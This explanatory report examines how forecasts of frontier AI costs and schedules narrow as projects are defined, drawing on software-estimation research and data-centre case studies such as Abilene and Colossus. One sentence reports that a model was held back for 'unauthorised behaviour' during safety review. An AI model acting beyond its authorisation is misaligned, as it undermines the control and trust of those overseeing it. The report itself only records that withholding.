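# How forecasts of frontier AI schedules and costs narrow as projects are specified

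## What is being forecast, and what it means to specify an AI project

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It consists of a large model, trained on text and other data, and the software that lets people use it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build these systems, and they have to forecast how much a system will cost and when it will be ready long before it exists. They sign contracts for chips and electricity based on these forecasts, and investors, customers and governments plan around them. Engineers in older fields generally expect forecast errors to shrink as a project takes shape, an expectation that software managers call the cone of uncertainty. Frontier AI may not follow the same pattern, because a developer can know how many chips it will use, and for how many weeks, without knowing what the resulting model will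 be able to do.

### Estimates, targets, budgets and commitments

When a company announces that a model will arrive in the spring and cost $500 million, it may be giving an estimate, a target, a budget or a commitment. An estimate is what will probably happen. A target is what the people on the project are aiming for. A budget is the money or effort set aside, usually the estimate plus a reserve, and a commitment is what the company has promised to outsiders. Jørgensen's *How Much Does a Vacation Cost?* compares the problem to working out the cost of a holiday. Suppose a family expects to spend $3,000, hopes to spend only $2,500 and sets aside $3,600. If the trip costs $3,300, the family has exceeded its estimate and its target but stayed within its budget. Someone who hears only that the trip came in under budget can't judge how well the family predicts costs.

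Professionals mix these up too. *Software effort estimation terminology* (Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2005) reviewed eight popular textbooks and 23 research papers on software estimation. Only one of the books and two of the papers made clear whether an "effort estimate" was the most likely amount of work, the budget, the price or something else. The exact counts deserve some caution because two members of a single research group did the grading, but three of 31 is a small share.

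Confusing these kinds of estimate changes the measured overrun. In one Norwegian software company, Grimstad and colleagues found that projects overran their estimates of most likely effort by 11% on average, while projects whose estimates included a risk buffer used 8% less effort than estimated. Without the buffers, which were typically 10 to 20%, the second group would also have overrun by about 10%. The two groups predicted effort about equally well but had answered different questions. This confusion also caused a political row over an earlier survey by two of the same researchers. The survey measured overruns against what contractors privately thought most likely and did not examine whether anyone exceeded a budget. A Norwegian newspaper used the results for a front-page story about government IT projects overrunning by 6 billion kroner a year, and members of parliament took them as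 proof of waste.

It is easy to make the same mistake with figures that AI companies publish. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Because that figure is a budget and a commitment, ending the year close to it would show that OpenAI could sign the contracts and pay the bills. It would be poor evidence that OpenAI can predict what a given system will cost.

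Even a real estimate can look more accurate than it was. One of the three authors once worked as an architect on a project that involved about 40 people, changes to five systems already in operation, and a fixed deadline. The team estimated that it could probably deliver in time, with little to spare. Work on one system then slipped by two weeks, which delayed the whole project because everything else depended on that system. The team still delivered every function on time and on budget by reducing the testing, and luckily only minor failures followed. An outside survey would have recorded a nearly perfect forecast, although the team had forecast the date of a properly tested system and delivered a less tested one. Grimstad and colleagues also encountered the opposite distortion, in a project that seemed to have overrun by 50% but had overrun by only 10% once they allowed for functions that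 were not in the original plan. An AI developer can likewise meet a date by delivering less or checking less, so a date means little without a description of what was due on it.

### How a frontier model is made

The work begins with securing chips and power. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described buying computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead in the prospectus it filed for its sale of shares in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites an earlier Reuters report, based on a confidential draft, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. So a developer commits to its largest expense first, often before it has decided what to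 train. Delays at this stage come from construction and supply problems, such as a late building or a missing grid connection.

Researchers next run small experiments to find out which ideas deserve a large run. This stage gets little public attention but costs a great deal. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs which produced OpenAI's released models took only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion it spent on computing for research and development in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, but all three suggest that a forecast of the final run alone leaves out most of the cost. The schedule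 is uncertain at this stage because nobody knows beforehand how many ideas will fail before one works.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most of the cost is the use of those chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that energy made up only 2 to 6% of the cost of developing four well-known models of 2020 to 2023. A developer that knows its chips and the training compute can calculate the length of the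 run with a short formula, and fitted curves called scaling laws relate the compute to the loss. The run can still take longer if machines fail or engineers have to repeat part of it.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into something useful. Developers show it examples of good answers, reward it for correct or welcome ones and penalise bad ones. The work needs less computing than pretraining and much more labour. (Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff account for 29 to 49% of the cost of whole projects, including equity.) For a forecaster, the most important feature of this stage is that it has no set length. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers alternate between further training and tests until the results meet the specification they want, whereas pretraining ends roughly when the planned computation is done.

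The final stage is testing and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's staff, and another before public release. It acknowledges that the company's requirements slow releases. A model that fails goes back for more work, so a failure mainly delays the project. A test can also stop a project before training begins. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic raised its safety and security standards in autumn 2026 and postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January.

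### The four parts of a specification

To specify a project is to fix things about it, and for a frontier model there are four things to fix.

The first is its resources, meaning the chips, power, money and time set aside for it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 graphics chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

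Specifying a project also means choosing a recipe, which is the model's size, training data and training method. For example, a developer has a recipe if it has decided to train a model with 500 billion adjustable weights on 20 trillion words of text and then reward it for solving mathematics problems.

A capability target is what the finished system is supposed to be able to do. A fairly exact target would be to solve the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad as well as a human gold medallist.

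Release conditions are the tests of quality, safety or security that a model must pass before its developer trains it further, uses it or releases it. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

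The developer largely decides a project's resources and recipe, and these are settled once it has bought the chips and chosen the data. A capability target or release condition, however, is a result the model has to achieve. Defining that result precisely makes it easier to tell whether the model has achieved it, but doesn't by itself make the model achieve it sooner or show when it will.

A project can therefore be settled in one part and undecided in another. Anthropic has contracts for computing capacity that run to 2045, but it cannot have a recipe for the models it will train near the end of them. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides that capacity between training, research and customers, so the total can be fixed while any one model's share remains undecided. Conversely, a laboratory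 may have an exact target, such as a proof of a particular theorem by a particular date, but no settled idea of how to build the system that would reach it. A developer can also reopen a part that was settled. If it raises its safety standard halfway through, its release conditions change, and a forecast that relied on the old standard now describes a different project.

### How to read a ratio and a range

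The simplest measure of a forecast is the forecast-to-actual ratio, which is the forecast cost or duration divided by the actual one. A perfect forecast has a ratio of 1.0. A lower ratio means the project cost more or took longer than forecast, so the average 11% overrun in the Norwegian company corresponds to a ratio of about 0.90.

A single figure gives no hint of how sure the forecaster was. For that one needs a range, and a common choice is the 80% range, which is meant to contain the outcome four times in five, with one chance in ten of landing below it and one in ten of landing above. Epoch AI has published ranges of this kind for the final training run of GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI released in early 2025. It put the number of chips between 40,000 and 100,000, the length of the run between 90 and 165 days, and the rent of one chip between $1.50 and $3 an hour. The cost is the product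 of these:

cost = chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

The geometric midpoints of the ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour, which give a cost of roughly $390 million. Multiplying the three low figures gives $130 million and multiplying the three high ones gives $1.19 billion, but that span is too wide for an 80% range because the three quantities would rarely all be low or all be high. If their errors are independent and roughly symmetrical in proportion, the 80% range for the cost is about $205 million to $750 million. If OpenAI had forecast $300 million and then paid $400 million, the ratio of forecast to actual cost would be 0.75, and the actual cost would be well inside the range.

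One hit like this proves little. A forecaster who gives many 80% ranges should miss with about a fifth of them, and one who never misses is making them too wide. The easiest way to express a range's width is to divide its top by its bottom, which here gives about 3.7. Forecasts usefully narrow when this ratio falls and the ranges still contain the outcome about 80% of the time.

Epoch AI made its estimate after the run was over, from satellite images, press reports and market prices, and the cost was still uncertain by a factor of almost four. For frontier models, the "actual" in the ratio is often an outsider's estimate, and it depends on what is counted. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at $40 million counting electricity and hardware depreciation during the final run, and at $800 million counting the purchase of the hardware. A forecast of $100 million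 would have been 2.5 times the first figure and one-eighth of the second.

Forecasts of dates have a similar problem. Jørgensen's *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy of Software Development Effort Estimation* lists the estimation of moving targets among the field's weaknesses, and AI models change a good deal. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, after holding back GPT-6.1. That release date can be used to calculate an accuracy ratio for a forecast of "the next Astra", but not for a forecast of GPT-6.1.

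Separating the four parts lets us ask which of them must be fixed before forecasts narrow. If fixing the resources is enough, cost forecasts should narrow as soon as a company signs a contract for its chips. If the recipe also matters, they should narrow again when researchers decide what to train. But if the date depends mostly on a capability target or a release condition, it could stay uncertain until the model passes its tests, no matter how precisely the developer has fixed everything else. Cost and schedule forecasts would then narrow at quite different times.

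## Software projects: do estimates improve as the work proceeds?

Software managers have argued about this question for decades and have records of thousands of finished projects, while AI developers have no comparable records. The software records support the cone of uncertainty less than its popularity suggests, and some of the apparent narrowing in them would occur even if nobody's judgement improved.

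### Where the cone came from

The idea that estimates improve as a project proceeds began with chemical plants. Cost engineers had to price a plant before it was designed, and in 1958 they published a classification of estimates with a range of error for each class, along with diagrams showing the error shrinking as the design advanced. A plant could cost anywhere from half to double its earliest estimate. Barry Boehm, who had studied software costs at the American company TRW, drew a similar diagram for software in his 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics*. Steve McConnell, founder of the consultancy Construx, popularized it in the 1990s.

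McConnell (2010), in *Software Development's Cone of Uncertainty*, gives the error that skilled estimators make at successive stages of a project:

| Stage | Low limit | High limit | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial concept | 0.25x | 4x | 16 |
| Approved product definition | 0.5x | 2x | 4 |
| Requirements complete | 0.67x | 1.5x | 2.2 |
| User interface design complete | 0.8x | 1.25x | 1.6 |

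If a team has only an initial concept and guesses that the work will take a year, it could take anywhere from three months to four years. Once the team has designed the user interface, the range for the same guess narrows to roughly ten to fifteen months. McConnell puts that point about 30% of the way through the project's calendar time, so most of the narrowing comes early.

Boehm wrote in a footnote that he had set these ranges subjectively and meant them as 80% limits, but many people have taken them for measurements. In *The Cone of Uncertainty*, a chapter of his 2013 book on software folklore, Laurent Bossavit recalls using the diagram in his own teaching before he bought Boehm's book and noticed the footnote.

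Bossavit also traces how this opinion came to be treated as a finding. In 1990 the researcher Luiz Laranjeira cited the same section of Boehm's book as an empirically validated study and built a mathematical model on the curve. McConnell's 1996 book then cited Laranjeira's research as a reason to think that accuracy depends on how fully a team has defined its software. In 2010 McConnell still attributed that claim to research but cited none. Defenders of the cone sometimes point to NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, which published ranges based on its own experience in a 1984 handbook. At the requirements stage, its ranges run from about 0.57 to 1.75 times the estimate, close to McConnell's figures. But they come from one laboratory that wrote most of its programs in Fortran, and a table of typical ranges doesn't show whether the forecasts for any given project improved.

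McConnell presents the cone as the best accuracy that skilled estimators can achieve. He says that a poorly controlled project produces a "cloud", with estimates that stay bad until the end. In his account, uncertainty falls only when people make decisions that remove variability from the project, such as what the product will do, what it won't do and how users will operate it, so giving the estimator another week doesn't by itself improve the estimate. If people later redefine the product, the uncertainty grows again. An article in *Communications of the ACM* defends the cone in a similar way, as a map of what people know and don't know about a project over time.

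This explanation of why estimates might improve is sensible, but it makes the cone hard to test. If a company's estimates fail to converge, McConnell can reply that its managers didn't control the projects well enough. If the estimates are more accurate than the cone allows, he attributes that to luck. Bossavit concludes that the cone has no predictive power and mainly helps people win arguments with naive managers.

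### Forecasts from finished projects

The best-known evidence against the cone comes from Landmark Graphics, a software company in Houston. Todd Little, who worked there, used the estimates that project managers had given in their status reports, so he didn't have to rely on anyone's memory. His full set contains 923 forecasts from 121 projects. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) summarises his results for 106 projects, which on average took twice as long as their managers had originally estimated, with the worst overrunning by nearly 700%.

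Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, found that the accuracy of the forecasts followed a lognormal distribution, which means that errors spread evenly in proportion around the typical error. If the typical project takes twice its estimate, one that takes four times its estimate is about as likely as one that finishes on time. He also found that the range of uncertainty was "nearly identical throughout the project", so the managers' forecasts did not narrow into a cone. The data came from one company, which is a small basis for a general rule. The projects were also all commercial products "for market", according to the description of Little's talk *The Uncertainty Surrounding the Cone of Uncertainty*. A company developing its own product can change what the product includes more freely than a contractor can, so forecasts of contract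 work might behave differently.

Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef, two Dutch researchers, compared Little's data with forecasts from other organisations in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010). They scored the forecasts with the estimation quality factor, a measure that the software consultant Tom DeMarco proposed in the 1980s. It takes into account every forecast made during a project and how long each one stood:

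estimation quality factor = area under the actual value ÷ area between the forecasts and the actual value

Suppose a project lasts ten months and costs $10 million. For the first five months its managers forecast a total cost of $6 million, and for the last five they forecast $9 million. Their forecast is off by $4 million for five months and by $1 million for five more, which makes an area of 25. The actual cost over ten months makes an area of 100, so the factor is 100 divided by 25, or 4. Its inverse, 25%, is the average error over the life of the project as a share of the actual cost.

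The organisation that Eveleens and Verhoef call Y had a median factor of 8.5 across 140 projects, which means that forecasts for the median project were off by about 12% on average. Its forecasts converged on the outcome as the work went on. Organisation X had a median factor of only 0.43 across 867 projects, an average error of 233%, and its forecasts didn't converge. Since a forecast can't be more than 100% too low, errors this large must come mainly from forecasts far above the actual figure. For example, a forecast that stayed at 3.3 times the eventual cost throughout a project would give a factor of 0.43.

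Organisation X forecast so badly because it judged its projects by the definitions in the Chaos Report, a much-quoted Standish Group survey that counts a project as successful only if it comes in on time and within budget with all its planned functions. Managers therefore asked for far more than they expected to need. Spending $3 million of a $10 million budget counted as a success, whereas overspending a $3 million budget by $300,000 did not. Managers also had little reason to lower a padded figure halfway through, because that would only remove their safety margin. The figures were called forecasts, but they served their purpose as budgets.

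Forecasts converge more easily, as organisation Y's did, where managers lose nothing by correcting a number in either direction. Landmark's forecast dates were typically too early, the opposite of the error at organisation X. A company that wants its products on sale soon may well favour managers who promise early dates, although Little's figures alone can't show that this was the cause. In each of these organisations, forecasts reflect managers' incentives as well as their knowledge.

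### Why totals converge even if judgement doesn't

A forecast of a project's total cost includes the money already spent, which is known. As the work proceeds, that money makes up more of the total, so the forecast becomes more accurate even if estimates of the remaining cost don't improve.

Let p be the share of the work that a team has done, and let k be the factor by which it misjudges the rest. If k is 2, the team thinks that twice as much work remains as really does. The ratio of the forecast total to the actual total is then

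forecast-to-actual ratio = p + k(1 − p)

For a team that always doubles the remaining work, and for another that always halves it, the ratios are:

| Share of work done | Remaining work doubled (k = 2) | Remaining work halved (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.95 |

Plotted together, the two columns form a cone, although neither team has become better at estimating. The plot can keep this shape even if a team gets worse. If a team overestimates the remaining work threefold when 90% is done, its estimate of the total is still only 1.2 times the actual total.

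In an extreme case, a manager says every month that the project will be finished next month, and it takes 24 months. At the halfway point the manager forecasts a total of 13 months, 54% of the actual figure. The forecast rises to 19 months (79%) in month 18 and 23 months (96%) in month 22. Someone looking only at the totals would see steady improvement, even though the manager's estimate of the remaining time was always one month.

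McConnell's cone narrows too quickly for this arithmetic to explain all of it. If a team starts with his limits of 0.25 and 4 times the actual figure and does 30% of the work without learning anything about the rest, its forecasts of the total will lie between about 0.48 and 3.1 times the actual figure. McConnell's limits at about that point are 0.8 and 1.25. To stay within them, the team's forecasts of the remaining work would have to be between 0.71 and 1.36 times the true amount, a much narrower range than at the start. His diagram therefore implies that people learn a lot early in a project, which may be true, but the only support for the particular numbers is Boehm's judgement.

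The fair test is the remaining-work ratio, k in the formula, which is the forecast of the remaining work divided by the work that actually remained. Suppose a project has spent $6 million, its managers expect a total of $12 million, and it finally costs $10 million. They overestimated the total by 20%. But they expected to spend another $6 million and needed only $4 million, so they overestimated the remaining work by 50%. If the ratio moves closer to 1.0 over many projects, people really are learning to forecast them.

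Organisation Y still looks good by this standard. If spending is even and k stays the same, the average error in the total is half the error in the remaining work, so an average error of 12% in the total would correspond to misjudging the remaining work by about 24%. But Y's managers could have misjudged the remaining work by that much from the first day until near the end, so the convergence of Y's totals isn't evidence that they learned as they went.

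The meaning of Little's result also depends on what he measured. The abstract of his article refers to "project duration" without specifying whether this is the whole duration or the time remaining. He almost certainly measured the time remaining, because he found that forecasts kept missing by the same wide margin until the end, which forecasts of the whole duration can't do. Suppose a project estimated at 12 months takes 24. In month 22, even the most optimistic forecast of the total must be at least 22 months, or about 92% of the actual figure, but a forecast of the remaining time can still be far off. If he did measure remaining time, Landmark's managers were about as bad at judging the last few months of a project as they had been at judging all of it, and their forecasts of the total would still have formed a cone.

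A customer waiting for the product would still have benefited from that cone. If the true remaining time always lies between half and double the forecast, a forecast of 24 months gives a range of 12 to 48 months, while a forecast of two months gives a range of one to four. Someone could book a launch event in the second case, even though the manager is no better at estimating.

The remaining-work ratio also has weaknesses. Small slips near the end of a project produce large ratios. If a team expects to finish in one week and takes two, its estimate counts as wrong by a factor of two. A team that drops three features in the last month will also appear to have overestimated the remaining work.

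### Projects that leave their requirements open

Many software teams work in short cycles, called iterations, and decide what to build at the start of each one rather than all at once. McConnell argues that such a team goes through a small cone of uncertainty in every iteration. Before it works out the requirements for an iteration, its high estimate is about four times its low one. With iterations of less than a month, a few days of defining requirements and designing the interface can reduce that ratio to about 1.6.

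A team that fixes the length of its iterations knows when each one will end, but can't be sure how much it will have built by then. According to McConnell, the team gives up the ability to predict several iterations ahead what combination of cost, schedule and features it will deliver. Managers can hold the date and the budget steady for a year, but they can't also know which features they will have at the end of it.

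McConnell describes a compromise that many teams choose. They define most of the requirements and design the interface in the first 30% of the calendar time, then build and release in short iterations, leaving some room at the end for features nobody has thought of yet. He expects this to keep the error to about 25% in either direction. These figures, like the rest of his cone, are guidance rather than experimental results. Whatever the exact numbers, careful estimation can't make up for not having decided what a later iteration will contain. An AI developer that fixes a release date and a computing budget but not what the model will be able to do has much the same problem.

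### Ranges that are too narrow

People who build software are also poor at judging how uncertain their estimates are. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken describe an experiment by Connolly and Dean in which student programmers gave ranges they thought were 98% likely to contain the effort a task would take. The ranges contained the actual effort only 60% of the time, and about 70% after the students were trained in how to choose the minimum and maximum.

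An overconfident range may need to be widened more than it seems. Suppose a manager expects a job to take between 8,000 and 12,000 hours and claims 98% confidence, but such ranges contain the outcome only 60% of the time. If errors follow a lognormal curve centred on the middle of the range, a true 98% range would run from about 5,600 to 17,200 hours. Its top would be about three times its bottom, compared with one and a half times for the manager's range.

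The students' tasks took less than a week each, so Jørgensen and colleagues also examined more than 100 real projects at six organisations. About 30% had used ranges for individual activities, but only three of these had recorded the actual hours under the same headings, which left 49 activities to check. The researchers added 13 student projects lasting about three months, whose members gave 90% ranges. They concluded that the ranges were generally much too narrow. The shortage of usable records may help explain why, since people who never compare their ranges with the outcome have little chance to learn that they are overconfident.

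The same three industrial projects missed their estimates of total effort by only 15%, 6% and 13%. Some activities take longer than expected and others take less time, so much of the error cancels in the total. A team can therefore predict its total effort quite well while having little idea which parts of the work will go wrong. That becomes dangerous when one part holds up all the others, as in the architect's project with five connected systems, where a two-week slip in one delayed everything.

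Jørgensen and colleagues note that ranges from formal statistical models tend to contain the outcome more often than those from human experts, but are sometimes too wide to be meaningful, so widening ranges isn't a complete answer. A narrower range doesn't prove better judgement either. A team that quotes 6 to 18 months in January and 9 to 12 months in June may have learned something or may just feel more confident, and only a record of its earlier ranges could show which.

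### The long tail of overruns

Even honest ranges can mislead people who assume that errors beyond them will be mild. Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected data on 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from private-sector sources and half from US government agencies. They had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The estimates came from the final business case, when someone decided to go ahead. They divided actual cost by estimated cost, so higher numbers are worse.

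The median was 1.0, so the estimate for the typical project was about right, and projects came in under their estimates about as often as over. This undercuts one of Bossavit's objections to the cone, that it is symmetrical while real projects mostly overrun. His objection fits schedules better. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, studied 1,355 public-sector projects that cost an average of $130 million and found that the typical one had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than expected.

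The mean in the larger study was 1.8, however, because a minority of projects went badly wrong. The most extreme was a small job to customise some workflow software, with an estimate of $1,500, which ended up costing $425,000. Above a ratio of 2, the overruns followed a power law, a curve on which very large values are rare but far more common than on the familiar bell curve. With the exponent of 2.3 that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted, the chance that a project which has already doubled its estimate will exceed x times that estimate is

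(x ÷ 2)^−1.3

The fitted tail contains 495 projects, roughly a tenth of those with cost data. On the fitted curve, about 41% of these projects would cost more than four times their estimates, 12% would cost more than ten times, and the average cost would be 8.7 times the estimate. They raise the average for the whole set from about 1.0 to 1.8 times the estimate. An ordinary reserve of 10 or 20% would cover many of the small overruns but almost none of the overrun on a project in the tail.

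These figures are approximate. The point at which the tail begins is quite uncertain, and above a ratio of 10, overruns were even more common than the curve implies. The sample probably also understates the problem. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to provide data, and firms that keep good records and are willing to share them may run their projects better than most. The data also exclude cancelled projects. Schedules have a milder tail. For the 962 projects with usable dates, the fitted curve implies that about 20% of those that doubled their planned duration also quadrupled it.

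Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the tail arises because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. To test this, they simulated a project with 300 components, about half of them unconnected and one connected to 75 others. They gave one component a random overrun and passed it along the connections to every component it could reach. Across 5,000 runs, the total overruns roughly followed a power law, even though the initial overruns did not. They assumed that an overrun passes to each connected component at full size, and they took the largest possible overrun from the real data, so the simulation shows only that dependence could produce such a tail. But the explanation fits what engineers report about connected systems, where faults often appear when a team tries to combine the parts. By then the team has spent most of its budget, and its forecast of the total may have looked accurate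 for months.

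## Data centres: forecasting a conventional construction project

An AI data centre is a group of large buildings full of computers, with the equipment to power and cool them. It is the part of a frontier project closest to ordinary engineering, because builders have put up such buildings before and can finish one without discovering anything new. Early forecasts should therefore be at least as reliable for data centres as for any other part of AI.

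### Five classes of estimate

Cost engineers, whose work on chemical plants inspired the cone of uncertainty, still classify estimates by how far a design has advanced. The best-known scheme comes from their professional body, AACE International, whose *18R-97* (2020) applies it to process industries such as chemicals. The table gives the classes as summarised by Western Power, an Australian electricity company. The ranges are 80% ranges, and the last column is added here.

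| Class | Share of definition completed | Typical use | Widest range | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–2% | Screening a concept | −50% to +100% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1–15% | Studying feasibility | −30% to +50% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 10–40% | Authorising a budget | −20% to +30% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 30–75% | Controlling costs or bidding | −15% to +20% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 65–100% | Checking a bid | −10% to +15% | 1.3 |

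Each class also has a narrower range, which in Class 1 is 3% either way. Suppose engineers estimate that a campus will cost $15 billion. If they have barely begun the design, the widest Class 5 range is $7.5 billion to $30 billion. Once they have completed the design, the narrowest Class 1 range is $14.55 billion to $15.45 billion.

These figures rest on more evidence than McConnell's cone. The committee that wrote the guideline compared many companies' practices, and a copy attached to a tender on CanadaBuys (2021), the Canadian government's procurement site, also cites research linking certain risks to cost growth and delay. But a finished design doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. AACE International classes estimates solely by how fully the project is defined and treats accuracy as a secondary characteristic. Its version for roads and railways, *98R-18* (2020), adds that many other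 risks affect the accuracy range.

### Abilene

The $15 billion in the example is the size of the joint venture that financed a 1.2-gigawatt campus at Abilene, Texas, according to Husch Blackwell, a law firm that worked on the deal. The campus is the flagship of Stargate, a programme of data centres for OpenAI. According to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026), developers originally planned to mine cryptocurrency there but changed their designs after ChatGPT set off an AI boom.

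In July 2024 Crusoe (2024), the company building the campus, announced a 200-megawatt data centre that would come online "in the coming months" and later expand to 1.2 gigawatts. The deal it signed that autumn began with two 100-megawatt buildings, due to go live in 2025 according to its lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), and the other gigawatt was still only planned. By March 2025 construction of six more buildings had begun, and Crusoe (2025) expected to energise the original two in the first half of that year and complete the other six in mid-2026.

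The tenants changed during the project. Oracle was going to lease the site and sublet it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use (Raffetto, 2025, *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings*). In the end, Oracle owned the chips and OpenAI used them.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reconstructs what happened from satellite images, permits and company statements. Oracle began delivering racks of chips in June 2025, so part of the first building may well have had power on time, but the whole building was running only by late September. The second was running by late December, and buildings three and four followed in about May 2026. On 10 September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of capacity. Epoch AI estimates, by extrapolating from the pace of the earlier buildings, that the last two were running by 1 November,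 which would bring the total to 824 megawatts.

The 824 megawatts cover only the computers, while the promised 1.2 gigawatts also include cooling and everything else on the site, so the difference is not a shortfall.

The table compares the forecast time for the work with the time it took. It uses the last day of each forecast period and treats Epoch AI's November date as correct. The November 2025 forecast is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and the April 2026 forecast is from its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

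| Forecast made | Event forecast | Months forecast | Months taken | Remaining-work ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, Crusoe | First two buildings by end of June 2025 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 0.37 |
| March 2025, Crusoe | All eight buildings by mid-2026 | 15.4 | 19.5 | 0.79 |
| November 2025, Epoch AI | 1 gigawatt of total power in July 2026 | 8.8 | 11.9 | 0.74 |
| April 2026, Epoch AI | All eight buildings by end of September 2026 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 0.84 |

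The forecasts for the later buildings missed by about four months, then three, then one. That is an improvement for someone waiting for the computers, but the proportional error in the remaining work hardly changed, as seems to have happened at the software company Landmark Graphics. Four forecasts from two forecasters can't establish much, and they don't all predict the same event. Crusoe promised to energise the first two buildings, which can mean switching on the power before the computers are ready, and that may account for much of the 0.37.

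Even the state of the site was sometimes unclear. In April 2026 Epoch AI counted four buildings as operational. Five days later Oracle put the operating capacity at 200 megawatts, equivalent to two buildings, and Epoch AI revised its timeline. A month earlier, published completion dates for the other six buildings had ranged from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

Still, if the November date is right, the second phase took about 27% longer than planned, a much smaller overrun than Landmark's average. Costs are harder to judge. The $15 billion is money raised, so it is closer to a budget than to an estimate. Epoch AI's estimate of $31.2 billion for the finished campus includes the chips, which the joint venture probably didn't buy, so comparing the two figures wouldn't show how accurate the forecast was.

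A forecast of the eight buildings under contract at Abilene was wrong by months, but a forecast of OpenAI's expansion there would have been entirely wrong, because OpenAI did not go ahead with it. OpenAI considered taking the campus to about 2 gigawatts, but no one had signed the lease for the expansion when it dropped the idea in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* attributes the decision to failed financing talks, a winter outage in the cooling system and a wait of roughly a year for power. Microsoft then took over an adjacent 900-megawatt project.

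### Colossus: starting before the power arrives

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built two campuses in Memphis, Tennessee, much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work on the first began in a former Electrolux building in April 2024, and by early September the site had 139 megawatts of computing capacity. Its capacity reached 340 megawatts by July 2025. A third substation then looked complete for months but had no visible connection to the building.

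xAI began Colossus 2 in March 2025, when it bought a million-square-foot warehouse. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers on the site by late August, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that a gigawatt was possible three months later. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that the site would pass a gigawatt of total power in February 2026, which matched xAI's projection of 12 months from the start of work.

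Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's computing capacity at 490 megawatts in April 2026 and 946 in mid-June. With cooling included, the site's total power probably passed a gigawatt between those dates, 13 to 15 months after xAI bought the warehouse. That is extraordinarily quick, but later than Musk had suggested. He had spoken of a gigawatt when the site opened in January, although satellite images showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*.

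By the end of November Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1,246 megawatts, the most of any AI data centre it tracks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 890 to 1,740 megawatts. These estimates often depend on counting cooling units from above, and Epoch AI notes that a unit's real capacity can be half or double the modelled figure, depending on fan speed.

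The company saved time by not waiting for the grid. Colossus 2 ran mainly on gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, and the local utility did not connect it until the end of November 2026, over a year after its first computers started. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* cites SemiAnalysis's observation that the company now starts projects well before deciding how to power them. This is poor practice by AACE International's standards, because a project without a chosen power source is far from fully defined.

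It also moved the uncertainty from the utility to regulators and courts. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) describes a threatened lawsuit over 27 turbines that allegedly lacked permits, a permit for 41 turbines, an appeal against that permit and a federal suit. In November Mississippi regulators announced that they would uphold the permit. They had also sought fines of about $6.1 million over groundwork that they said began too early at three of the company's sites. Those fines are less than 0.02% of the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in June, so they may give a company on a tight schedule little reason to wait for approval.

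### What a finished design settles

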